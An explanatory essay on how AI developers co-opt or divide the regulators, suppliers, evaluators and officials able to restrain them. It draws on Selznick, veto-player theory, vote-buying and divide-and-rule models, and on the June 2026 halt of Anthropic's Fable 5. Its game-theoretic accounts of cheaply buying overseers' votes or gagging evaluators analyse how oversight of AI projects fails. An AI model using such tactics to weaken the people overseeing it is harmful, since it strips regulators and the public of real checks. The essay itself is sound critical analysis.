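# How AI projects win over the people and institutions able to restrain them

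## What does it mean to win over those who could restrain an AI project, and who are they?

A frontier AI project is a company's or a state's effort to build AI systems at least as capable as any that exist. It needs specialised chips, electricity, money, scarce engineers, permits, customers and a government willing to let it proceed, and other people control most of these. A constraining actor is any person or body able, alone or with others, to slow the project, set conditions on it or stop it. Constraining actors can include lawmakers, regulators, employees, company directors, suppliers, voters, allied states and outside evaluators, which test or audit a developer's models.

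When a person or institution able to restrain an AI project objects to it, the project's leaders may comply, move the work elsewhere, fight the objection in court or at the polls, or win the objector over. Winning people over is ordinary in politics and business, and often harmless. A regulator does her job if she drops an objection after reading sound test results, but not if she drops it because she hopes the developer will hire her. An outsider may see no difference between the two decisions. Sociologists call it co-optation when an organisation brings possible opponents inside to remove the threat they pose.

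### The halt of Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading developer's newest models off the market in an evening. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5, and had safeguards that kept it from answering certain questions on cybersecurity and biology. Moon (2026) reported the shutdown three days after the launch, in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

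According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the company could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

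The Commerce Department used an "Is Informed" letter, with which it tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Congress had already granted the power, so it did not have to vote again.

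NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had discovered a way around Fable's safeguards, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude. The halt therefore required both the partner's evidence and the department's decision to withhold permission.

Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In the fuller statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company added that officials had described the weakness to it only verbally. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government did not publish its own in enough detail for outsiders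 to judge between the two.

The restriction lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a limited set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about a hundred of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address" security risks and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. The Financial Times, as Engadget quotes it, has "detect" instead of "deter", which would be a weaker promise. The effects also reached Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which at the government's request first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only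 to partners the administration had approved.

This is strong evidence that one executive department can quickly stop the release of a model, but weaker evidence that anyone can stop development. The order governed access to two finished models. It shut foreign staff out of them but did not forbid Anthropic to train another. The order's legal basis is also uncertain, since Ghaffary and Eastland note doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all. According to Moon, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute. It objected to the procedure and the evidence behind this order.

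### Offers, roles and persuasion

A project can win over a person or institution able to restrain it through offers, roles or persuasion. An offer provides something of value, such as money, a contract, shares, a job or political support. A role gives the person or institution a place in or near the project's decisions, such as a board seat, membership of an advisory council, a testing agreement or a part in drafting a standard. Persuasion changes what they believe about the project's risks, its benefits or the drawbacks of delay. For example, critics of the June halt argued that it gave Chinese developers time. In practice, these methods overlap. A paid seat on an advisory council is both an offer and a role, and early access to a model gives an evaluator both evidence and a standing it could later lose.

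None of these is improper in itself. From here on, co-optation means bringing a person or institution able to restrain a project into an arrangement that both weakens their will or ability to refuse and leaves their reasons for restraint unanswered.

Suppose an official opposes the release of a model because it might help criminals break into hospital computers. The developer uses honest persuasion if it shows her tests in which the model gives such criminals no useful help, lets her staff repeat them, and leaves her free to refuse if the results differ. They compromise if the developer removes the riskiest functions and delays the release by two months, while she gives up her demand for a full year. The project itself has then changed in response to her concern. In co-optation, the model stays the same and her situation changes. She joins the developer's safety council, and her agency comes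 to depend on the developer's engineers for its testing. If she then refused publicly, she would lose her seat and her agency would lose the engineers' help.

Whether a payment compensates or co-opts depends on whose harm the objection concerns. If a developer pays a town for the noise and water use of a data centre, it answers the town's objection, because the money goes to those harmed. Paying the official in the hospital case would not answer the objection, because the patients at risk would receive none of the money. Those who speak for others, as most regulators and lawmakers do, can rarely accept compensation for themselves without leaving the people they represent exposed.

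The definition depends on effects and does not require bad intent. A developer may consult critics because it sincerely wants their advice, and the critics may still find a year later that they have stopped criticising it. Regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence turns policy against the public interest, can grow out of many such arrangements that looked reasonable at the time.

Scholars define co-optation differently. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson define it as absorbing challengers through practices that look cooperative but give them no new advantages. The challengers then no longer appear independent, so they lose their legitimacy and eventually their political relevance. By that definition, a group that gains something substantial has not been co-opted. The broader definition used here includes a union that wins large pay rises and then drops its safety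 demands, because the pay had nothing to do with safety.

Holdo argues in *Power Games* that even elites who care only about keeping power may prefer conditional cooperation to co-optation, because it generates legitimacy that co-optation does not. Their choice depends on whether legitimacy serves their goals. Applied to AI, this implies that a developer who wants an evaluator's approval to count with the public has reason to leave the evaluator independent, while one who only needs the evaluator to stay quiet lacks this reason.

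The end of the Fable halt, for example, is hard to classify. It was a compromise if Anthropic strengthened its safeguards to meet the objection, but persuasion if officials looked again and concluded that the flaw was minor. NDTV Profit notes that neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal, so the public record does not show which it was. The agreement to develop protocols together is also ambiguous, because it gives the government a standing role in the company's future releases and the company a role in designing its own oversight.

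### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The American sociologist Philip Selznick established the idea of co-optation in the study of organisations with his book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 as a federal corporation to dam the Tennessee River, sell electricity, produce fertiliser and develop a poor farming region. As a new federal body with wide powers, the Authority had reason to fear local resistance, so its leaders adopted a doctrine of "grass roots" administration, under which it would work through the valley's existing institutions as a partner of the people who lived there.

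After examining the Authority's partners, Selznick concluded that it had adapted less to the people in general than to established institutions with "the power to smooth or block its way" (quoted in Betz's 1964 thesis, *Philip Selznick*). The Authority's leaders then found it convenient to treat those institutions as if they were the people. Selznick drew on this case to define co-optation as taking new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence".

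He distinguished two kinds of co-optation by the need each meets. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it has to establish its legitimacy or reach a public in order to administer a programme. It gives outsiders a visible role but keeps the decisions for itself. In the valley, farmers' associations and electricity cooperatives had such roles. Informal co-optation responds to pressure from particular centres of power, and here the organisation concedes real influence, usually without announcing it. In the valley, that influence went to the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which were closely linked to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the lobby for better-established farmers.

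The concession changed the Authority. It first delegated its farm programme to the colleges. Its own agricultural department then filled with people from the same circle, who defended the colleges' positions from within. In time the Authority sided with this constituency against other federal agencies, among them the Farm Security Administration, which served poor and tenant farmers. It also retreated from its early policy of keeping broad strips of public land around its reservoirs. No one had decided at the outset that a reforming agency should adopt the views of the local farm establishment. Betz explains that, in general, daily decisions create precedents, alliances and personal loyalties, which harden until it is difficult to use the organisation merely as a tool for its original purpose. *New Organizational Leadership*, a later essay on international bodies that enlist private partners,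 summarises Selznick as finding that co-optation can shift leadership from one organisation to another.

Selznick described a related danger in his later study of communist parties. A party that kept to itself had no influence, but one that merged too readily with other groups could dissolve into them. Members it sent to work inside another organisation might come to put that organisation's interests first. Ministries and companies run the same risk when they second staff to each other.

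Selznick worked from a single case, one agency in the 1930s and 1940s, so it is unclear how far his theory generalises. Betz reports that many critics also faulted him for treating organisations as if they had an identity and needs of their own. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the Authority's creation and early years, offers a conflict model instead, in which the critical events were New Deal quarrels, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". In that model, the farm establishment's influence owed more to who won these conflicts than to the organisation's adjustment to its surroundings. Neither account gives much support to the idea of a strong organisation that absorbs its opponents and stays the same.

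If an AI company grants a defence ministry real influence in return for its support, the company's own priorities may move towards the ministry's. Actors with the power to block a project are also more likely to obtain real influence, while weaker ones receive a seat on a committee. The tenant farmers of the valley, for example, had strong reasons to object but little they could withhold.

### Ranking the actors: grids, attributes and vetoes

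Managers and political scientists have built several tools for identifying who can withhold something a project needs. Managers use stakeholder analysis, and its simplest form is the power and interest grid, which textbooks usually credit to the management scholar Aubrey Mendelow. The analyst lists everyone who can affect the project or be affected by it, estimates how much power each has over the outcome and how much interest each takes in it, and places each in one of four boxes. The standard advice is to work closely with those who have both high power and high interest, keep the powerful but uninterested satisfied, keep the interested but weak informed, and spend little effort on the rest.

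The grid appeals mainly because it takes only minutes to draw. But "power" lumps together very different abilities, and the positions can quickly go out of date. On 8 June 2026, an analyst might have placed the Commerce Department among the powerful actors with a modest interest in Fable 5, but that placement would have been badly wrong four days later.

In their 1997 paper *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay more attention to an actor the more of three attributes they see in it. Power is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, through force, material means or symbolic means such as public esteem. Legitimacy is a general perception that the actor's claim is proper. Urgency combines time pressure with the claim's importance to the actor. An actor with one attribute gets little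 attention, and one with all three gets priority.

Knowing which attributes an actor has is more useful than knowing how many. The 1997 article calls an actor "dominant" if it has power and legitimacy but no urgent claim. The Commerce Department was roughly in that position until the report about the bypass gave it an urgent claim as well. An actor with legitimacy and urgency but no power is "dependent" because it must rely on someone else's power. The article's example is the residents of Prince William Sound after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, who needed the state government and the courts to press their case. Actors can gain or lose attributes, so one that looks negligible today may matter a great deal after it finds an ally or an emergency arises. However, the theory describes what managers notice, and managers can be mistaken.

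In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis starts from formal rules and defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The analyst identifies the status quo and the actors who must agree to a change, then works out which outcomes each actor prefers to the status quo. If there is no outcome that all of them prefer, the status quo remains.

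Suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured from 0 to 10, and current law is at 2. One legislative chamber would like 6, the other 5, and the president 3, and each accepts any rule closer to its own ideal than current law is. The first chamber then accepts anything between 2 and 10, the second anything between 2 and 8, and the president anything between 2 and 4, so a new law can pass only between 2 and 4. If a developer persuades the president that current law is exactly right, his ideal moves to 2 and he rejects any change. No stricter law can then pass unless a supermajority overrides him, even though neither chamber has changed its mind. In the original case, adding a fourth veto player with an ideal of 4 would have made no difference, because it would accept everything the president accepts.

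The example also shows that a veto protects the status quo. If a developer needs a permit to build on an empty field, the permit office can restrain the project by refusing one. But if a project is already free to continue and a legislature considers restricting it, anyone who can veto the new law could protect the project. Counting vetoes without considering the status quo can therefore make a protected project look restrained.

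### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented developer, plans to start a very large training run in nine months at a new data centre. It has raised half the money and received a third of the chips. The table lists who could restrain it. The entries are judgements about a typical case, and a particular country's law could change any of them.

| Actor | What it can withhold | Can it act alone? | How fast? | What it wants |
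|---|---|---|---|---|
| National executive | Permission to export, share or release the model | Yes, where existing law grants the power | Hours to weeks | Security, control of a strategic technology, credit for national success |
| Legislature | Votes for public money or for legal permission | No; it needs majorities and usually the executive's assent | Months to years | Re-election, safety and jobs for constituents |
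| Local authority and power utility | Building permit, grid connection | Often, for one site | Months | Tax revenue, affordable electricity, contented residents |
| Investors and lenders | Money | Only if no one else will fund the project | Weeks, at a funding round | Returns, limited exposure to scandal or lawsuits |
| Chip supplier | Chips not yet delivered | Nearly, if no rival has an equal product | Weeks to months | Sales, a spread of customers, good relations with governments |
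| Cloud provider | Computing capacity, evidence of flaws | Sometimes | Days to months, depending on the contract | Revenue, security, success for its own AI products |
| Employees | Labour, inside evidence | One can disclose; only many can stop the work | Days | Pay, shares, work they can defend |
| Directors | Approval of budgets and of the chief executive | No; a majority must agree | Days | The company's value or mission, protection from liability |
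| Outside evaluator | Evidence, endorsement | It can refuse to endorse but cannot halt the run | Weeks | Access to models, funding, a reputation for independence |
| Voters | Votes | No | The next election | Safety, work, lower bills |
| Allied state | Chips or chip-making machines, sites, market access | Yes, if it hosts a supplier that no one can replace | Weeks to years | Security guarantees, a share of the technology |

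On a power and interest grid, the national executive, the chip supplier and the utility would probably rank highest, while the evaluator and the individual employee would rank low on power. The evaluator would rank somewhat higher if legitimacy and urgency were also counted, because it has a recognised right to speak about risk and a frightening test result would make its claim urgent. It would still have to rely on someone else's power, most plausibly the executive's, much as Amazon's report had consequences once the Commerce Department acted on it.

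Fewer parties have a real veto than it might appear from the table, because many can stop Larkfield only if it has no alternative. The utility can block this site, but it can only delay the project if Larkfield holds an option on land in another region. An investor can likewise only cause delay when others are waiting to invest. Export permission has no substitute inside the country that grants it, which helps to explain why the June letter had such force.

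The ranking also changes over time. The chip supplier can withhold the most today, when two thirds of the order is outstanding, and almost nothing once the last rack arrives. Investors regain leverage whenever the project runs low on money. The evaluator has little to examine before training begins and matters most between the end of training and the release. Employees can withhold their work at any stage if enough of them do it together. The same offer to the supplier would therefore affect restraint quite differently in the first month than in the ninth.

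Several rows of the table also cover more than one actor, and a project may win over one ministry without winning over the whole state. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department while suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label the company a supply-chain risk. Lutnick described his approval of Fable 5 as a way to ensure "alignment across the US Government", which suggests that other offices had to be satisfied too.

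The larger weakness of grids and lists of attributes is that they rank actors one at a time. If two suppliers could each fill Larkfield's whole remaining order, each would look weak alone because Larkfield could turn to the other, but they could stop the run if both refused. Similarly, five directors on a board of nine can dismiss the chief executive, but an analyst who scored the directors separately would find that each had little power. Tsebelis's method shows how vetoes combine, but only among actors whose consent the change requires, which mostly excludes evaluators, employees and voters. Joint restraint is also fragile, because each member may do better by leaving the group. The evaluator's low score is perhaps the most misleading, because if the evaluator stops reporting its findings, the ministry keeps all its legal powers but may never learn that it has a reason to use them.

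## When can an offer to a few defeat the whole group?

Joint restraint can fail because members doubt that the others will join, or because one of them gains by leaving. Game theorists model the doubt with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They can catch a stag only together, and each then gets 10. Either can catch a hare alone and get 4. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

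Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, because in each case neither hunter can do better by changing only her own choice. Which one they reach depends on trust. A hunter expects to do better with the stag only if she thinks her partner is more than 40 per cent likely to turn up. Two agencies that could refuse to license an AI project may be in a similar position. Together they would obtain strict safety conditions, but an agency that refused alone would obtain none and would quarrel with its own government.

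*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) uses the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma to sort the many tactics called "divide and conquer". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so cooperation lasts only while the players expect to meet again and value what they would lose by betrayal. Posner and colleagues then add an outsider whom the players' cooperation would harm, and who can sabotage their communication, pay bribes or impose penalties.

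All three methods work on the hunters. If the outsider stops them from talking, their confidence in each other may drop below 40 per cent, although no payoff has changed. If he pays one hunter 3 to hunt hares, she needs to be 70 per cent sure of her partner to keep hunting the stag. If he pays her slightly more than 6, hares become better for her whatever her partner does, and her partner, who is paid nothing, gives up the stag as soon as she hears of it. If he threatens to fine each stag hunter 7, the stag becomes worth less than a hare, so neither hunts it and he never has to collect the fine.

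Dividing a group can also serve the public, as when antitrust authorities break up price-fixing cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Posner and colleagues therefore ask when the tactic raises social welfare and when it lowers it. Answering that requires comparing what the outsider gains with what everyone else loses.

### Five overseers

Suppose an AI project would gain 30 if nobody restrains it, and five overseers, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva, would each lose 10. The losses might be harm to the people each overseer represents, measured in the same units as the project's gain. The losses total 50, so the project cannot compensate all five overseers and still profit. If it needed everyone's agreement, it would have to accept restraint. Restraint is also the better outcome overall, because the losses exceed the gain by 20.

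Now suppose a halt requires four of the five votes. The project offers Ada and Ben 10 each for their votes, and each can only accept or refuse. If both accept, only three overseers still want a halt, which is too few. Ada and Ben break even, the project keeps 10, and Cleo, Dan and Eva lose a total of 30. Ada will not take less than 10, because if she refused, four overseers would vote for the halt and it would pass. She might take much less if the harm fell on the people she represents and the money went to her.

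The cost of defeating the group depends on how many votes a halt needs.

| Votes needed for a halt | Overseers the project must buy | Cost at 10 each | Result for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | Loses 20, so it does not try |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | Loses 10, so it does not try |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Breaks even |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | Gains 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | Gains 20 |

A group is cheapest to defeat when it can halt the project only by unanimous vote, and most expensive when any member can halt it alone. The order reverses when the project needs permission to start. If four of the five members must approve it, the project has to buy four of them for 40, so it gives up. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could halt Fable 5 on its own, so winning over other departments would have helped Anthropic only if they had changed Commerce's mind.

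### Exclusive contracts

Economists worked out this logic in a dispute over monopolies. A monopolist sometimes asks its customers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from a new rival. Economists of the Chicago school doubted that such contracts could keep the rival out. They argued that customers lose more from the lack of competition than the monopolist gains, so the monopolist could not afford to compensate them for signing.

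In *Naked Exclusion* (2000), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley restate their 1991 reply to the Chicago argument. They accept that the argument normally holds, but say it fails if the rival needs a minimum scale to survive and customers expect the tactic to succeed and cannot coordinate to defeat it. No single customer can then save the rival, so none has any bargaining power. In the limiting case, the monopolist pays nothing for its contracts.

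Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the argument in 2000 by adding a route that does not depend on the customers' failure to coordinate. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, set out the combined result for offers that everyone can see. Let N be the number of buyers, p the monopolist's profit from each captive buyer, x each buyer's loss if the rival stays out, and m the number of signatures that keeps it out. If exactly m buyers sign, every signature matters and costs x. The monopolist can then afford to exclude the rival only when

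N × p ≥ m × x.

If more than m buyers sign, no single signature matters, and the price can fall to zero.

The overseers fit this formula, with N = 5, p = 6 (the gain of 30 spread over five people), m = 2 and x = 10. Since 30 exceeds 20, the project can pay two overseers in full, but it may not have to. If every overseer expects the other four to endorse the project, each concludes that her own refusal would change nothing and endorses it in return for a small courtesy. All five have then approved a project that harms them all, though any four could have stopped it if they had trusted one another to refuse.

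Outside evaluators could face the same problem. Suppose a developer offers several of them access to a model on condition that they publish nothing without the developer's approval. An evaluator that dislikes the condition may still accept it, because it expects a competitor to take the work if it refuses. The condition then becomes normal, although every evaluator would have preferred that they all refuse.

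### Paying only the voter who decides

One way to win over a group at no cost depends on its members' pessimism, which can fade. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost even without that pessimism, if they can reward decisive votes differently from others.

Suppose a halt needs four of the five overseers' votes. The project promises each overseer who votes against the halt 11 if her vote decides the outcome, and one cent if it does not. Ada's vote decides the outcome only when exactly three others vote for the halt. She then ends with 0 if she votes for it, and with 1 if she votes against it, since she loses 10 and receives 11. In every other case her vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting against the halt earns her a cent. She therefore does better by voting against it whatever she expects the others to do, and so do Ben, Cleo, Dan and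 Eva. All five vote against the halt, so no single vote decides the outcome and the project pays five cents in total.

The overseers have to believe the project would make the large payments, even though it never makes them. The most it could owe is 22, if exactly two overseers voted against the halt, and a project that gains 30 can afford that. The scheme fails when a single vote is enough for a halt, because if all five overseers vote against the halt, each of them has decided the outcome and the project owes 55, which is more than it gains.

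The scheme is also weaker if overseers suffer for casting the vote itself, whatever the outcome. If Ada and the other four would each suffer 2 in shame or lost reputation for a vote they could not defend in public, a cent is no longer enough, and the project has to pay each of them slightly more than 2. The total is a little over 10, far more than five cents but still only about a fifth of the harm. The scheme also requires a contract that few officials would sign and that bribery laws would usually forbid. It is useful mostly for showing that the amount needed to buy a committee's votes may have little to do with the harm the committee is there to prevent.

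### Approaching members one at a time

Simpler promises can achieve almost the same result. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) models a leader who visits committee members in turn, with every offer and answer public. Chen and Zápal have in mind deals such as President Lyndon Johnson's with Charles Halleck, a Republican congressman from Indiana. Johnson secured his support for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research facility at Purdue University. A leader who buys votes may have the better cause, as Johnson did.

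In the earlier example where a halt needs four votes, the project needs two overseers on its side. It promises Ada a token sum, payable if the vote takes place. If she refuses, the project can still buy two of the remaining four overseers for 20, which is less than its gain. Her refusal would only delay the outcome, so she accepts unless the delay is worth a lot to her. Ben accepts for the same reason. Chen and Zápal call such members dispensable. In their model, the leader, who plays the project's role, succeeds whenever her gain exceeds the combined losses of the least opposed members whose votes she needs. She must be able to cover those losses, although she ends up paying almost nothing.

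Payment in advance makes the leader stronger still. Suppose that two votes are enough for a halt, so the project needs four overseers. Their losses add up to 40 and promises fail. If the project pays as it goes, events run as follows:

1. Ada receives 10 immediately. If she refused, the project would need all four of the others, at 40, and would give up.
2. Ben also receives 10. If he refused, the project would need all three who remain, and the cost of 30 would swallow the whole gain.
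3. The project now needs two of Cleo, Dan and Eva. If Cleo refused, it could buy Dan and Eva for 20 and still collect 30, because the 20 it has already spent is gone either way. Cleo is dispensable and accepts a token.
4. Dan accepts a token for the same reason, because Eva could replace him.

The project has spent about 20 to win a vote that it could not have won with promises. Promises fail because the project still has to pay them. After promising Ada and Ben 20, it would have only 10 left to gain, so Cleo could stop it by refusing. Money already spent doesn't reduce what the project still stands to gain, so it has no such reason to turn back. But paying in advance doesn't help when one vote is enough for a halt, because the project then needs all five overseers and has to pay 50 from the start.

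A buyer who wants to be certain of the result may prefer to bribe more members than the vote requires. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find that the cheapest bribes that guarantee a result are small public offers to a large majority, whose members accept because each expects the proposal to pass anyway. They also find that a committee costs more to buy when it combines a high majority requirement with diverse members, and less when it is larger, votes transparently or votes sequentially. Adding overseers can therefore make a group easier to buy, because each newcomer makes it less likely that any one member's refusal will matter.

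### The ruler's counter-offer

The project moves first in these examples, but Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, study the case where the opponents move first and the ruler can respond. They wanted to explain how rulers such as Mobutu in the Congo and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic could plunder their countries for three decades with little popular support.

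Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, here called North and South. The ruler lives on taxes, income from natural resources and foreign aid. The groups can remove him only if both agree. If they do, a permanent democracy follows, in which they pay no tax and share the resource income equally, but the aid stops. Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler announces taxes and payments, which may differ between the groups.
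2. Either group may propose to remove him. If neither does, his announcement takes effect.
3. If North, say, makes the proposal, the ruler announces new taxes and payments before South replies.
4. If South agrees with North, the ruler falls. If South refuses, he stays, the new terms apply for this period, and the next period begins in the same way.

A numerical example based on the model's equations shows what South would do. Without tax, each group gets 40 per period from its work. A 50 per cent tax raises the most money. The ruler then gets 20 from each group, the group keeps 10, and the remaining 10 is lost because people work less. Resources yield 20 and foreign aid 10. Under democracy, each group would have 40 from its work plus half the resource income, or 50 per period.

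When North proposes to remove him, the ruler can tax North at 50 per cent, exempt South and give South all the money he has. South would then get 40 from its own work, 20 from North's taxes, 20 from resources and 10 from aid, for a total of 90. From the next period on, he would tax South at 50 per cent again, and it would be back to 10. He cannot credibly promise anything better, because he would gain by breaking the promise once the danger had passed. South must therefore compare 90 now and 10 in every later period with 50 in every period.

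Let β be the weight that a group gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff today. South sides with the ruler if

90 + 10β/(1 − β) ≥ 50/(1 − β),

which holds when β is 0.5 or less. The fractions simply add up all the later periods. At that level of impatience North knows that South would accept the ruler's terms, so North does not make the proposal. South stays silent for the same reason. The ruler taxes both at 50 per cent for ever, takes 70 in each period, and never pays the bribe that protects him.

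Patient groups do restrain the ruler. If β is 0.7, the same counter-offer would no longer satisfy South, because the democratic future counts for more. He then avoids a challenge by lowering everyday taxes in advance, in this example from 50 per cent to about 9. He still keeps his office, and he can now threaten to raise a group's tax from 9 per cent to 50 if it challenges him. In the harsher case he could not make this threat, because the group already paid the maximum.

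An investigator who searched this ruler's accounts would find no bribes and no punished rebels. A group with no objection would also stay silent, so silence is poor evidence of whether people consent or whether anyone has influenced them. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that a version of the model with uncertainty would produce occasional challenges and punishments, which is closer to what historians report.

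### What strengthens the ruler

Foreign aid is the clearest help to the ruler, because he can spend it on a counter-offer and his opponents lose it if they win. Without aid, the ruler in the numerical case can impose the full tax only if β is below about 0.43. With aid of 30, he can do so up to 0.6. Impatience also helps him. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a period in the model is longer than a year, so a β below one half may not be unreasonable.

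Natural resources give the ruler money for a bribe, but they also make democracy more attractive. He can offer South the whole resource income once, while South would get half of it in every period under democracy, so resources strengthen him when β is below one half and weaken him when it is above. Productivity also has opposing effects, because a more productive South has more to gain from democracy, while a more productive North yields more tax for bribing South. In the numerical case, higher productivity makes the economy easier to plunder when β is below 0.4 and harder when it is above.

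In the working paper's formal analysis, greater inequality between the groups makes unrestrained kleptocracy less likely (Proposition 2). This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists greater inequality among the conditions that favour kleptocracy. The more productive group has the most to gain from democracy and costs the most to buy off, so a very productive group forces the ruler to lower at least that group's taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the cattle owners of Botswana and the sugar planters of Mauritius as groups strong enough to have had this effect.

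The result depends on the order of moves. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a ruler who waits until both groups have agreed and then chooses which to buy off. He would pick the less productive group because it is cheaper, and inequality might then help him. They find the order in their main model more plausible for the countries they study. The footnote's order is probably more realistic for an AI project, since a company that learns of a coalition among agencies or suppliers can usually choose whom to approach.

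The strategy also requires the ability to answer a proposal before the coalition is final and to treat the groups differently. Rulers have both powers where institutions are weak, and the theoretical model applies to AI companies only to the extent that they have them too. AI companies cannot tax anyone, and in most democracies they face courts, a press and rival parties. But they can often make a late offer, and they can give one supplier a long contract or one agency early access to an AI model while offering the others nothing.

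### What people did in the laboratory

The models assume that players calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the exclusive-contract argument on real people. Some played a seller who offered payments for exclusivity, and others played buyers who decided whether to accept. In some versions the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, while in others it could favour one of them. Landeo and Spier also varied whether the buyers could exchange non-binding messages before deciding.

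In this experiment, communication protected the buyers only when the seller had to treat them equally. The game then resembled a stag hunt, and when buyers could talk, they resisted exclusion more often and sellers made more generous offers. When the seller could favour one buyer, talking led to divide-and-conquer offers instead. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could favour one of them than when it could not.

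Landeo and Spier also compared games in which a seller chose the terms with games in which the payoffs were fixed in advance. Exclusion was significantly more common when a seller chose the terms, so part of the danger came from a person adapting them to the buyers. A follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), added a player as the potential rival. Buyers were better at coordinating to let the rival in when it could communicate with them.

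Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, are more optimistic about talk. In their game, a leader can take 6 from a victim. Half of it is destroyed, and the leader keeps 2 and gives 1 to a second player, the beneficiary. The leader fails only if the victim and the beneficiary both challenge, and challenging always costs something. A beneficiary who cared only about money would never challenge, and a victim who knew that wouldn't either.

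Some beneficiaries did challenge the leader. Leaders exploited victims less often when the same people played repeatedly than when they met once, but still did so at least half the time. Repetition also helped leaders, who used it to pick the previous round's rebellious beneficiary as the next victim. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the players' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had rebelled, beneficiaries became significantly more likely to resist.

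Messages reduced exploitation substantially, even in repeated games. The beneficiary's message mattered most because the victim could learn from it whether anyone else would join a challenge. The others therefore most need to hear from someone who has already received a share, but that person also has the most to lose by speaking up.

The results probably differ in part because Cason and Mui fixed the bribe at 1. Their leader could choose a victim but could not raise the payment when the players began to cooperate. Landeo and Spier's sellers could adjust their offers, as a company or a government usually can, so their less encouraging result is probably the better guide where a project has money to spare. Both experiments used small groups whose members represented only themselves. A regulator who answers to a minister and the press may be harder to tempt, or may be easier to tempt if other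 people bear the harm.

### Secret offers and costly quarrels

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer find that secrecy can undo the strategy of dividing a group. Suppose the project plans to pay Ada and Ben 10 each, and overseers see only their own offers. The project can then secretly offer Cleo 1. She assumes that Ada and Ben still have their offers and will accept, so she expects the halt to fail whatever she does, and she takes the 1. The project now needs only one more vote and can drop Ben, so it pays 11 instead of 20. Because it would always be tempted to do this, the plan to pay exactly two overseers in full is not an equilibrium.

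The conclusion also holds if Cleo is more suspicious and assumes that the project has chosen its other offers to suit itself. According to Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, the paid strategy works only under strong and unrealistic assumptions, such as that an overseer who receives a surprising offer believes everyone else has received the same one. In laboratory experiments, Landeo and Spier likewise found that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably.

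Even when offers are secret, all five overseers may give in without payment if they expect the others to give in, whatever they believe about hidden offers. Secret offers also don't always stay secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer mention binding public announcements and clear rules about who qualifies for payment as reasons why discriminatory contracts may survive in practice. Publishing the terms could therefore help the project as well as its critics, because it shows every overseer that the others have a reason to give in.

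The political scientist Brenton Kenkel doubts that rulers gain from a divided population. In an early version of his model, which the blog Duck of Minerva summarises, groups split their effort between productive work, resisting a conqueror and fighting one another. When they fight one another, they put less effort into resistance, so the conqueror can take a larger share of what they produce, but they also work less and produce less. The lost output generally outweighs the larger share, so although a conqueror does best to exploit existing divisions, he would usually be better off with a united population.

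The published version, *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* (Kenkel 2023), distinguishes more sharply between rulers by their source of income. A ruler who lives on natural resources or similar outside income gains from internal divisions, because they weaken resistance and barely reduce his income, while one who lives on what people produce loses from them. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that outside income makes dividing opponents more attractive, but their model describes a different tactic. Kenkel's groups fight one another, whereas North and South need only expect that the ruler would pay one of them to abandon the other. Kenkel's argument therefore counts against stirring up hostility more than against selective offers.

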